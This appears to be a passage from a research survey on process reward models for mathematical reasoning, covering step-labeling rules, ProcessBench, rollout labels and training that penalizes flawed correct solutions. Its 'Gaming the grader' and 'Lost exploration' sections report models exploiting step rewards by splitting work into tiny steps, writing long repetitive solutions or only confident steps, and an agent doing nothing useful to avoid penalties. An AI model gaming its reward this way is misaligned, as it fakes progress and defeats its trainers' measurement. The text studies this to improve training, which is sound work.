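| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.8% | 34.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 4.4% | 22.8% |
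| DeepSeek V3 | 3.7% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.2% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.7% | 43.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 2.4% | 16.5% |

The first column's figures for Qwen2.5-72B and QwQ-32B are doubtful because another table in the paper implies about 20% and 1%, respectively. Thinking models took fewer shortcuts by either count, but the rates depend heavily on the detector. The two judges agreed on 98.3% of steps, but high agreement is to be expected when nearly all steps contain no shortcut.

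Looking only at correct solutions also makes shortcuts seem safer than they are. Arcuschin and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in non-thinking mode, write 26 new solutions to problems on which it had taken a shortcut. Five of the 17 new solutions with a shortcut were correct, compared with eight of the nine without one. The sample is small, but it suggests that these shortcuts often lead to wrong answers, and that the search for flawed but correct solutions found mainly the cases where a shortcut happened to give the right answer.

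### Error counts and wrong answers

Chains with wrong answers usually contain more errors than chains with right ones. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models examined Nemotron-3-Super's solutions to the 2026 AIME problems, 80% of which reached the right answer. The panel found an average of 0.99 defects per solution when the answer was right and 4.86 when it was wrong. For defects it classed as fatal, the averages were 0.17 and 2.31. These figures imply that solutions with right answers contained about 45% of all defects and 23% of the fatal ones.

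This correlation does not show that the extra defects caused the wrong answers. A hard problem can produce both a wrong answer and many unrelated mistakes. The model attempted each problem 64 times, so comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem would remove much of the effect of difficulty.

Lee and colleagues instead traced whether later steps used each error. They found that most errors in reasoning models' chains did not feed into the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. The result held when a different model labeled the steps and the links between them. Non-reasoning models had few unused errors on AIME problems but many more on multiple-choice science questions, where a model can describe a molecule wrongly and still pick the right option.

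Like other dependency graphs drawn from the text, these can miss some effects. For example, an abandoned path may lead the model to try a better method.

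## How step graders decide what counts as an error

A step grader learns from steps with labels such as "right" and "wrong", which can show either whether a step is valid or whether the chain can still reach the right answer from there. The two kinds of label usually agree, but they differ on inert errors, which are invalid steps that don't change the final answer. Whether a grader penalizes inert errors therefore depends largely on which kind of label it learned from.

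### Four labeling rules

Developers mainly use four rules:

- **First-error rule.** Steps before the first error are right. The first error and everything after it are wrong.
- **Repair rule.** After an error, a step is wrong if it builds on the error, and right if it corrects the error or starts a sound new approach.
- **Rollout rule.** A step is right if rollouts that continue from it reach the right answer.
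- **Judge rule.** A step is right if a person or a language model considers it valid.

The table applies them to two reasoning chains for the pencil problem, both of which reach the correct answer. The first gives 12 × 8 as 98, corrects it with "wait, that is 96", and continues to 102 and 51. The second starts with the false statement that 12 is prime, which it never uses, and then calculates 96, 102 and 51.

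| Rule | 98 | Correction, 102, 51 | "12 is prime" | 96, 102, 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First error | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Repair | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Rollout | Right, if the model usually catches it | Right | Right | Right |
| Judge | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right |

Only the rollout rule accepts both errors. The first-error rule is the strictest, since it also rejects the correction of the 98 and the three sound calculations after the remark about 12.

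The repair rule and the judge rule can give different results when the model does not repair the error. If the chain continues with 98 + 6 = 104, the addition itself is correct. A judge who looks only at that step may accept it, but under the repair rule it is wrong because it builds on the incorrect 98. Judges can also follow the first-error rule or the repair rule, so their verdicts depend on their instructions.

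How much an inert error lowers a solution's score also depends on how the grader combines its step scores. Suppose it gives the four steps of the repaired chain 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95. Multiplying the scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, gives 0.04. Averaging them gives 0.73, and using only the last one gives 0.95.

### Stopping at the first error

Lightman and colleagues asked their labelers to mark each step as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral was for ambiguous cases, such as a subtly misleading step or a poor suggestion that is still technically valid. The researchers trained the grader only on steps up to the first incorrect one. In the repaired pencil chain, the labels would stop at the 98, so the grader would not be trained on the correction.

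"Let's Verify Step by Step" labels steps only up to the first mistake, partly to keep labeling costs down and partly to simplify comparison with outcome labels. If a solution is correct, both methods show that every step is right. If it is incorrect, both show that it contains a mistake, and the step labels also show where the first one is. This argument leaves out solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, although the paper discusses them elsewhere.

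In the main comparison, each grader picked one solution from as many as 1,860 for each of 500 competition problems. The grader trained on step labels picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. It clearly beat majority voting and a grader trained on final answers, and its lead grew as the number of solutions increased.

The two graders had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on a smaller scale, using the same solutions for both and the large step grader in place of human labelers. Training on step labels again produced the better grader. They also trained some outcome graders on whether the final answer was right and others on whether the large step grader accepted the whole solution. The second kind worked noticeably better, which they attribute to its treatment of flawed positives. This suggests that penalizing flawed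 positives can help a grader select right answers.

The labelers mostly saw convincing solutions with wrong answers, because these were the most informative. Most of the errors in the data therefore come from failed solutions, and the grader was probably trained on few inert errors from successful ones.

### What ProcessBench rewards

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turned the first-error rule into a widely used test. It contains 3,400 solutions by 12 Qwen and Llama models to problems from grade-school to olympiad level. For each solution, a grader must identify the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. Errors include wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts and missing justifications.

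Steps after the first error have no labels because their correctness can be unclear. If a solution calculates x = 2 when x is really 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but still use the wrong number.

The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies. If a grader locates the first error in a share a of the flawed solutions and recognizes a share b of the sound ones, its score is

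F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A grader that recognizes 95% of the sound solutions but locates only 4% of the errors scores 7.7%, so passing everything or flagging everything is a poor strategy.

ProcessBench rewards finding the first invalid step, whether or not it affected the answer. Suppose a chain begins with the remark that 12 is prime, then computes 98, 104 and 52, and the 98 is a mistake that makes the final answer wrong. A grader that picks the 98 gets no credit because the harmless remark comes first. Graders also get no credit for recognizing that a later step repaired an error.

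Among the solutions with right answers, the share that contained an error rose with difficulty:

| Problem set | Right answers with an error in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 51.8% |

These shares include missing justifications, and experts can disagree about how much justification a solution needs. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three experts and added up to two more until three agreed. They discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three agreed. Among the Omni-MATH solutions they kept and labeled as flawed, the first three experts had all agreed on only 47.8%.

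### Labels from rollouts

Expert labels are expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced a method that labels steps automatically, and reported that its labels correlated strongly with human ones. The method samples several rollouts from each step, often eight, and checks their final answers. A hard label counts the step as right if at least one rollout reaches the correct answer, while a soft label is the share of rollouts that do.

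Hard labels count a step as right if at least one rollout from it succeeds, so they can miss serious errors and mark correct steps as wrong. If an error lowers the chance of success from 99% to 30%, at least one of eight rollouts will still succeed 94% of the time, and the error will count as right. If a problem is so difficult that only 5% of rollouts succeed after a correct step, all eight will fail 66% of the time, and the step will count as wrong.

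Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared graders trained on rollout, judge and human labels. The rollout and judge labels covered the same solutions, while the human labels came from Lightman and colleagues' data. In the best-of-8 test, the grader chooses one of eight solutions and is judged only by whether that solution's final answer is correct.

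| Source of labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The grader trained on human labels was the best at finding errors and the worst at choosing answers. Zhang and colleagues explain that best-of-8, in which a grader picks one of eight solutions, scores only the final answer, so tolerating inert errors does not lower a grader's score. But the graders' best-of-8 results differ by only one percentage point, and none beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%.

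They then kept only the solutions for which the judge and the rollouts agreed on where the error was. This left about 40% of the data, and the resulting grader found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. But the filter would tend to remove inert errors, because the judge marks them as mistakes while the rollouts still succeed. The remaining errors are mostly both invalid and harmful, so the grader gets little direct training on harmless ones.

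In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat self-correction as a reason that wrong steps get labeled right. They argue that whether a step is correct should not depend on which model continues from it. In their method, a language model reads each successful rollout and checks whether a later step explicitly corrects the step being graded. If one does, the rollout counts as a failure. So if 95 of 100 rollouts corrected the 98 and ended in 51, those 95 would count as failures when grading the step that contains the 98.

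Correcting the labels raised their F1 against human labels from 0.521 to 0.685 for rollouts by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A grader trained on the corrected labels scored 44.3 on ProcessBench, compared with 30.4 for one trained on the original rollout labels. Xie and colleagues then retrained the grader several times, replacing any label that differed strongly from its own prediction, mainly to fix the opposite problem, in which correct steps look wrong because the rollouts failed later. This raised the score to 57.4.

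In one example, a solution factors 10,101 as 3 × 7 × 481 and contains the false claim that 481 is prime (it is 13 × 37). The grader trained on ordinary rollout labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100, the grader trained on corrected labels gave it 42.6, and the final version gave it 35.8.

The check looks only for explicit corrections, so it treats two harmless errors differently. It relabels the 98 as wrong because it is later corrected, but it leaves the remark that 12 is prime labeled as right because the rollouts succeed without mentioning it again.

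### Giving credit for repairs

Reasoning models often correct themselves, and graders trained on short solutions may not recognize the corrections. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, collected two sets of solutions with right answers, one in which every step was right and one in which the model had made errors and corrected them. They tested how often three existing graders accepted the solutions.

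| Grader | No errors | Corrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

The last of these graders was trained on rollout labels, which should penalize repaired errors less than unrepaired ones. But its training solutions probably contained few repairs, so it had little chance to learn this difference.

Yang and colleagues propose a repair rule with two parts. Under error propagation, a step that builds on an earlier error is wrong. Under error cessation, a step that corrects the error or introduces a new, error-free approach is right. The wording doesn't cover errors that later steps don't use. If a chain says that 12 is prime and then calculates 12 × 8 = 96, the calculation neither builds on the error nor corrects it. A sensible judge would presumably accept the calculation.

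OpenAI's o1 model applied the rule to produce 1.7 million training samples. Human checkers accepted 96.3% of o1's labels and 66.8% of GPT-4o's, so the choice of judge makes a large difference. The grader trained on o1's samples had an F1 of 0.828 for classifying individual steps, compared with 0.768 for the best of five other graders. The test favored the new grader because o1 had also helped label the test set. When choosing among 64 solutions to each MATH problem, the new grader picked a right answer 81.6% of the time, and the best other grader did so 77.8% of the time. The new grader's choice depended only on the score of each solution's last step, so an early error that the model had repaired did not count directly against a solution.

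The labels after the first error account for only a little of this improvement. Yang and colleagues trained two graders on the same solutions, but ended one grader's labels at the first error. Accuracy on MATH was 79.2% with the full labels and 78.0% with the shortened ones. On the 30 AIME problems, the difference was one problem. The repair rule describes long chains better, but this test does not show that it makes graders much better at choosing answers.

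They also labeled 1,000 solutions using rollouts from two different models. The two sets of labels agreed on only 79% of the steps, and agreement fell as solutions got longer. This is a problem if the labels are meant to measure whether a step is valid, but some disagreement is expected if they measure a step's effect, which depends on the model.

Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, train a grader that accounts for repaired errors. It uses the recovery recursion from the theories of error propagation, but for each step it estimates a new probability b that the step breaks a valid chain and a new probability r that it repairs an invalid one. Suppose the grader gives the 98 a b of 0.9. The probability that the chain has no unresolved error then falls from 1 to 0.1. If the correction gets b = 0.02 and r = 0.95, that probability rises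 to 0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.95. The step labels in the training data came from Lightman and colleagues' dataset and stopped at the first error, so the grader had to learn about repairs from solutions labeled only by their final answers. In a search that kept the highest-scoring partial solutions, it did 5.6% better on average than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM.

### The weakest link

Some graders learn without any step labels. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, assume that a chain is right only if every step is right. Their grader estimates the probability p_t that the chain contains an error by step t. It combines these estimates into one for the whole chain:

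p = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + … + w_T p_T, where w_t is proportional to e^(p_t / α)

Training adjusts p to match whether the final answer was wrong. A smaller α gives more weight to the highest estimates. If a three-step chain has estimates of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, p is 0.52 when α is 1 and 0.87 when α is 0.2. Using only the highest estimate would fit the assumption exactly, but it failed in practice because the grader gave nearly every step a probability close to zero until the last one, where it could simply judge the answer.

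With the weighted sum, the grader scored 37.6 on ProcessBench when built on a 3-billion-parameter model and 40.2 when built on a 7-billion-parameter model. The best comparable methods without human step labels scored 30.9 and 38.1, respectively. All four scores are well below the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues got with human labels.

Under this assumption, the training labels mark inert errors as correct. A chain that writes 12 × 8 = 98, later corrects the 98 and ends in 51 is labeled right throughout, which teaches the grader to accept the faulty step. Jia and colleagues regard such cases as noise. In a separate experiment with cleaner data, they replaced 20% of the sound training solutions with flawed ones still labeled right, and the average score fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. But 51.8% of the solutions that reached right answers to the Omni-MATH problems were flawed, a far larger share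 than the experiment tested.

They also acknowledge that the assumption fails when a model corrects an error. They suggest removing retracted steps and grading what remains, but have not tested this. Their method would remove the 98 before grading but keep the remark that 12 is prime.

### Over-criticism

A grader can also penalize solutions that contain no real error. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FlawedPositiveBench, a test built from ProcessBench solutions with right answers, in which the grader has to identify the solutions with flawed reasoning. Precision is the share of flagged solutions that are flawed, and recall is the share of flawed solutions that the grader flags.

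| Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 69.4% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 76.6% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 74.3% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 85.1% | 90.8% |
| FAPO-GenRM-4B | 87.5% | 91.4% |

Many graders found most of the flawed solutions but also flagged many sound ones. Ding and colleagues found that these graders often flagged trivial issues such as unsimplified fractions. An unsimplified fraction is not false, so it is not an error, even an inert one. Lightman and colleagues' neutral label could cover such cases, but a grader with only two labels has to mark them right or wrong.

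Ding and colleagues trained the last grader in the table from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Its reward depended on whether it recognized a flawed solution and how close it came to the first error. Training raised its precision by 18 percentage points, so small size alone does not explain over-criticism.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 solutions with right answers contain flawed reasoning. A grader that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 20% of the rest will flag 270 flawed solutions and 140 sound ones, so about a third of its 410 flags are mistaken. If developers used the grader to penalize flawed reasoning in training, those 140 solutions would lose reward for errors they did not contain.

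These rates are realistic. Of the 1,700 solutions with right answers in ProcessBench, 521 (about 31%) are flawed. If FlawedPositiveBench includes all of them, Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrongly flagged about 19% of the sound solutions.

Precision also depends on how common flawed solutions are. If only 50 of the 1,000 solutions were flawed, the same grader would flag 45 of them and 190 sound ones, so 81% of its flags would be mistaken. A grader that works well on olympiad problems could therefore flag mostly sound solutions on easy ones, even if it is equally accurate on both.

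### Validity and effect

The judge rule measures validity most directly. The first-error and repair rules also start from validity, but treat the steps after an error differently. All three can identify a false step that the model always repairs, but none measures how much an error affects the answer. They give the remark that 12 is prime the same label as a 98 that makes the answer wrong. A language model cannot easily judge this effect by reading the chain, since Du and colleagues found that language model judges were poor at identifying the steps that changed the outcome.

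The rollout rule comes closer to measuring an error's effect, but it measures the chance of success after a step, not the change that the error caused. A soft label of 0.45 for the 98 could indicate a load-bearing error if 95% of rollouts would succeed after the corrected step, or an inert one if only 46% would. The rule also misses false statements that never affect the answer but could still mislead a reader.

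In *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) argue that graders should judge whether a step is wrong separately from whether it helps to solve the problem. Their grader first predicts whether a step contains a mathematical error or an inconsistency, then uses those predictions to score the step. This two-stage design scored 67.7 on PRMBench, a test of subtle errors, compared with 64.9 for a version that made all its predictions together.

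The grader was trained with Lightman and colleagues' neutral label interpreted as "correct but suboptimal", although the original label also covered misleading steps. Its final score is meant to be high only for steps that are both free of errors and useful. The remark that 12 is prime should score low because it is false and doesn't help, and a step that combines a good plan with a harmless slip should score low because of the slip.

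## Training that penalizes wrong steps in correct solutions

An outcome reward gives a flawed solution the same score as a sound one if both end in the right answer. Supporters of penalizing wrong steps argue that this teaches models to guess and skip steps, and a guess that works on one problem may fail on the next.

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, put this argument into a formula. Let α be the probability that the model reasons validly and ε the probability that invalid reasoning still reaches the right answer. If valid reasoning always succeeds and a right answer earns 1, the average reward is

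α + ε(1 − α)

If a model reasons validly 60% of the time (α = 0.6) and guesses correctly in 20% of the remaining cases (ε = 0.2), the average is 0.68. Training could raise it to 0.76 either by making valid reasoning more common (α = 0.7) or by making the model a better guesser (ε = 0.4).

The formula fits lucky guesses better than inert errors. A model that writes that 12 is prime and then calculates 96, 102 and 51 is about as likely to be right as one that leaves out the false statement. Similar errors on other problems would lower its accuracy only if later steps used them.

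Models seem to reach some answers without deriving them. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* uses the term "miracle step" for a sudden jump to the right result after invalid or confused reasoning. When models were asked to answer competition problems without any reasoning, the right answer was among the 64 most probable ones for 83% of the problems that had produced miracle steps and 63% of those that had produced other flaws. Memorization may explain part of this. Rewarding short solutions may make the problem worse, because a short solution with the right answer is often right only by chance, as *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) notes.

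### Answer errors and step errors

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran an early comparison of the two kinds of feedback in 2022. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems from GSM8K. For each version of the model, people checked the steps of 200 solutions that had reached the right answer.

Some versions learned only from their own solutions with right answers, and others learned to imitate solutions written by people. The researchers also trained an outcome grader, which predicts whether the final answer will be right, and a step grader, which learned from human labels. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and a majority vote or a grader picked one.

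| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Outcome grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Own solutions that the outcome grader preferred | Outcome grader | 13.8% | 5.5% |
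| Human solutions, then steps that the step grader preferred | Step grader | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Under majority voting, the first two models got nearly the same share of answers right, but the outcome-trained model made many more step errors. The exact gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure is the average of 7.9%, which counts only errors that both raters saw, and 31.7%, which counts errors that either rater saw.

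The outcome grader reduced step errors almost as much as human step labels did. Its judgments matched the human labels on 85% of steps, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on for only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is easier for a grader to recognize a sound step than to work out the final answer. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps usually lead to wrong answers.

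The count of step errors included inert ones. In one solution, the model multiplied 6 face masks by 2 to get the right answer, 12, but explained that there are "2 days in a day". None of the training methods gave such a step a negative reward. The experiment therefore supports feedback on steps for anyone who needs the steps to be right, such as a teacher, but provides less evidence about whether penalties improve answers.

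### A lower reward for flawed positives

Ding and colleagues tested a penalty directly in FAPO, the 2025 project for which they built their grader of flawed positives. They first measured how common flawed positives are. Three models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, solved a set of competition problems, and Qwen3-32B judged the solutions. It found flaws in 20% to 40% of those with right answers, most often on problems that the model that wrote them rarely solved. During ordinary training with an outcome reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B became steadily more accurate, but the share of flawed positives stayed near 30%.

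In a preliminary trial, Ding and colleagues gave flawed positives the same reward as wrong answers. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose more slowly at first than with the ordinary reward, but later became clearly higher. They concluded that flawed positives help a model progress toward sound solutions. When a model cannot yet solve a problem soundly, its flawed solutions may be the only successes it can learn from.

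Their final method scores a sound solution 1, a flawed positive 0 and a wrong answer −1. It groups eight attempts at the same problem. As in DeepSeek-R1's training, it reinforces solutions that score above their group's average and discourages those that score below it. The table shows two such groups.

| Solutions in the group | Average reward | Sound, relative to average | Flawed, relative to average | Wrong, relative to average |
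|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sound, 2 flawed, 4 wrong | −0.25 | +1.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 5 sound, 2 flawed, 1 wrong | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 |

The method reinforces the flawed solutions in the first group and discourages them in the second. The switch happens when sound solutions outnumber wrong ones, however many flawed ones there are. Under the ordinary reward, flawed solutions would score above average in both groups. (The software also divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, which changes their size but not their sign.)

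The penalty can also apply to errors that the model later corrects, because the grader looks for the earliest paragraph that contains a mistake. Ding and colleagues accept this, arguing that self-correction helps early in training but becomes less desirable once a model can solve the problem directly. In their experiment, the penalized model's solutions became shorter over time.

The main comparison used Qwen2.5-32B.

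| Benchmark | Outcome reward | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 33.5% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 85.0% | 91.6% |
| MATH | 72.8% | 74.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 28.6% | 33.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science) | 51.0% | 53.1% |

The average rose from 51.0% to 54.8%, and the grader added less than 20% to the training time. When Qwen3-32B was used to check the solutions, the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning fell from 15.5% to 7.1% on AIME 2024 and from 10.9% to 1.7% on AIME 2025, but only from 45.7% to 42.0% on GPQA-Diamond. Human checks are stronger evidence, since Qwen3-32B had also labeled the grader's training data. Human reviewers found flaws in 15 of 60 correct answers without the penalty and 9 of 60 with it, a difference that could be chance.

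Larger penalties for flawed positives worked better on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The score rose from 32.1 with the full reward of 1 to 34.6 with a reward of ⅓, 36.8 with the default of 0 and 39.6 with −⅓. The paper's table lists two of these rewards as penalty sizes, but its formula makes the order clear.

Results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B need some caution, however. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that this model could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems in MATH-500 from the first 60% of their text. Even random rewards raised its accuracy on that benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The survey also warns about contamination on AIME 2024. The four-point gain on AIME 2025 is better evidence for the penalty, because it comes from a different model that was released before that competition took place.

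### Filtering solutions and crediting good beginnings

Ye and colleagues instead use a grader to choose which solutions to train on, a method they call PROF. In the standard setup, they sample eight solutions to each problem and train on four. Among the solutions with right answers, they discard those with the lowest average step scores. Among those with wrong answers, they discard some at random or, in a second version, those with the highest step scores. They keep the numbers of right and wrong answers as equal as possible. A flawed positive that the filter discards gets neither a reward nor a penalty.

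The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, including a rival method that adds the step scores to the outcome reward.

| Starting model | Outcome reward | Step scores added | PROF, random choice of wrong answers | PROF, scored choice of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
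| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Adding the scores to the reward made every model worse. The 7-billion-parameter model learned to write long, repetitive solutions, which raised its average step score. Filtering helped in five of six cases. PROF sampled twice as many solutions as the ordinary method, but it was still almost two points ahead when both used the same amount of computation. Filtering at random helped only slightly, so the grader's choices seem to matter.

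Too much filtering also lowered accuracy. Ye and colleagues kept the number of training solutions at four and raised the number sampled from 4 to 16, which gave the grader more influence over which four to use. Accuracy rose at first and then fell. The fall came later when the grader scored only the solutions with right answers.

The filter is not very selective. Claude classified as flawed 26.3% of the right-answer solutions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced before training. Discarding the half with the lowest step scores removed 65.9% of these flawed solutions, whereas discarding half at random would remove about 50%. Among the solutions kept, the flawed share therefore drops only from 26% to about 18%, and about two-thirds of the discarded solutions are sound.

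Claude found flaws in 8% of correct-answer solutions from the model trained on outcomes and 6% of those from the PROF model. The 8% figure is hard to reconcile with Ding and colleagues' finding that the flawed share stays near 30% during outcome training. The two studies used different judges and problems, and Ye and colleagues' figures before and after training may not cover the same problems. Still, outcome training may remove many flaws on its own.

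*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a method that penalizes solutions with wrong answers, but only from the first error onward. A solution that reaches the correct answer despite a wrong step still earns the full reward of 1. In a solution with a wrong answer, the steps before the first error receive a credit of 0.5 and the rest receive 0, and the method then subtracts the group's average. Suppose a model writes 96, then 102, then 102 ÷ 2 = 52, and the average is 0.4. The first two steps score +0.1 and the last scores −0.4, whereas an outcome reward would discourage all three.

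An inert error can still matter under this rule. If the same chain began with the statement that 12 is prime, a good grader would mark that as the first error, and the correct steps 96 and 102 would lose their credit.

On eight mathematics benchmarks, the method raised average accuracy from 33.7% to 35.4% for Qwen3-4B-Base, from 36.6% to 38.0% for Qwen3-8B-Base, and from 42.9% to 44.8% for Qwen3-4B without thinking mode. These gains show that a grader can improve training without a penalty for flawed positives. The gains are smaller than FAPO's, but the models and benchmarks differ too much for a fair comparison.

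### Which flaws account for the gain?

Ding and colleagues give the same reward, 0, to a lucky guess, a solution with two errors that cancel out, and a correct calculation that includes a false remark about 12. Ye and colleagues' filter also checks whether steps are valid without measuring their effects. So neither experiment can show which kind of flaw training has to penalize to improve accuracy.

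*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* comes closest to separating load-bearing errors from inert ones. The researchers sorted 131 flawed positives by hand. In 15 cases, the error did not affect the final answer, as when a model finds x = −5 instead of 5 but the question asks for |x|. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get ¼, and 21 were miracle steps. The other 73 involved missing checks, unproven assumptions or general rules inferred from a few examples.

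More than 15 of the errors may be inert. The largest category, with 34 cases, includes solutions that divide by x without checking that x is not zero. If x is 2, adding the check fixes the argument without changing the answer, so the omission is inert by the correction test.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a grader that scored each solution from 0 to 10 against a checklist for that problem. These scores replaced the outcome reward. Compared with a model trained on outcomes, the frequency of flaws changed as follows:

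| Flaw in a solution with the right answer | Outcome reward | Checklist reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle step | 175 | 50 |
| Missing check | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Error irrelevant to the answer | 67 | 118 |

Accuracy rose on all four benchmarks. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one sound, correct solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the checklists and judged whether solutions were sound, but a human check found no sign that it favored the new model.

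The model improved even though its irrelevant errors became 76% more common, so a drop in those errors cannot explain the gain. The researchers attribute the increase to more detailed solutions, which offer more chances for small slips. Penalizing irrelevant errors may still be useful, because there might have been even more of them without the checklist reward.

In a controlled experiment, researchers would use the correction test to sort flawed positives by the effect of their errors. They would also test pairs of errors together in case they cancel. They would then train copies of the same model, penalizing only lucky guesses in one, only cancelling errors in another and only inert errors in a third. Each copy would get the same number and size of penalties, and the researchers would compare the copies' accuracy on new problems.

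The experiment would also need a copy trained with penalties on randomly chosen solutions with right answers. When all eight solutions to a problem are right, an outcome reward gives them the same score, and the model learns nothing from that group. Penalizing some of them makes the scores differ. Some of FAPO's gain could come from this extra training signal, regardless of the flaws in the penalized solutions. Ye and colleagues' random filter is only a partial control because it discards solutions instead of penalizing them.

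None of these studies ran the full comparison, perhaps partly because of the amount of computation it requires. If a training batch has 512 problems with eight solutions each, half of the solutions reach the right answer, and 30% of those are flawed, the batch contains about 614 flawed positives. Sampling 50 continuations from the wrong version of one step in each, and 50 from the corrected version, would require about 61,000 rollouts, 15 times as many as the batch itself. A smaller study could sort the flaws once and train a classifier on the results.

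### Grader errors

The most direct objection to penalties is that graders make mistakes, and on easy problems most of the solutions they flag may be sound. In the earlier example, the grader flags 90% of flawed solutions and 20% of sound ones. If a flag reduces the reward from 1 to 0, sound solutions receive an average reward of 0.8 and flawed ones 0.1. The difference is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect grader, so training still favors sound reasoning.

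Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors in rewards mostly slow learning, although they can lower final accuracy when the amount of training is fixed. In one study they cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. But a step grader's errors are often systematic. If it always penalizes unsimplified fractions, the model will learn to simplify fractions, whether or not that improves its reasoning.

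Ding and colleagues limit the damage from mistaken flags by ranking a solution with a flagged step but a correct answer above one with a wrong answer. They also trained their grader only on solutions for which three separate judgments agreed on which step contained the error, or agreed that there was none. Using the trained grader produced a better final model than using the untrained one. But once sound solutions outnumber wrong ones, each mistaken flag makes the model less likely to produce a sound solution. Mistaken flags do less harm in filtering, because they only remove the solution from the training data.

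### Gaming the grader

Models can also learn to raise their scores without reasoning better. Ding and colleagues tried a reward based on the share of steps before the first error. The model learned to write only the steps it was very confident about, and its progress stalled. Liu and colleagues' first version rewarded every step before the first error, and the model instead split its work into many tiny steps.

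Each group changed its reward in response. Ding and colleagues used a single deduction for the whole solution, which gives the model less to exploit. Liu and colleagues stopped giving credit some way before the first error, so extra steps near the error earned nothing, and the number of steps fell substantially.

Keeping the final answer in the reward also helps, although the blended reward that Ye and colleagues tested still failed. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters trained on step scores alone often wrote chains that were plausible line by line but contradicted themselves. Models trained on both step and outcome rewards made fewer severe errors.

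### Lost exploration

A model that loses reward for every visible mistake may stop trying uncertain approaches. Ding and colleagues' preliminary trial fits this concern, since accuracy rose more slowly at first when flawed positives earned no more than wrong answers. *RLVP* (2026), which studies agents that act over many steps, describes an "inaction trap" in which the penalty becomes the main training signal and the agent avoids it by doing nothing useful. The paper recommends penalizing only specific bad actions that a program can check, but a false step in a proof is much harder to check than a forbidden command.

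FAPO reinforces flawed solutions until sound ones outnumber wrong ones. This protects exploration on problems the model finds hard, but on easier ones the penalty may still discourage it from trying an idea and correcting itself. Ding and colleagues count the shorter solutions as a gain in efficiency, but they did not test whether the model had become worse at recovering from errors.

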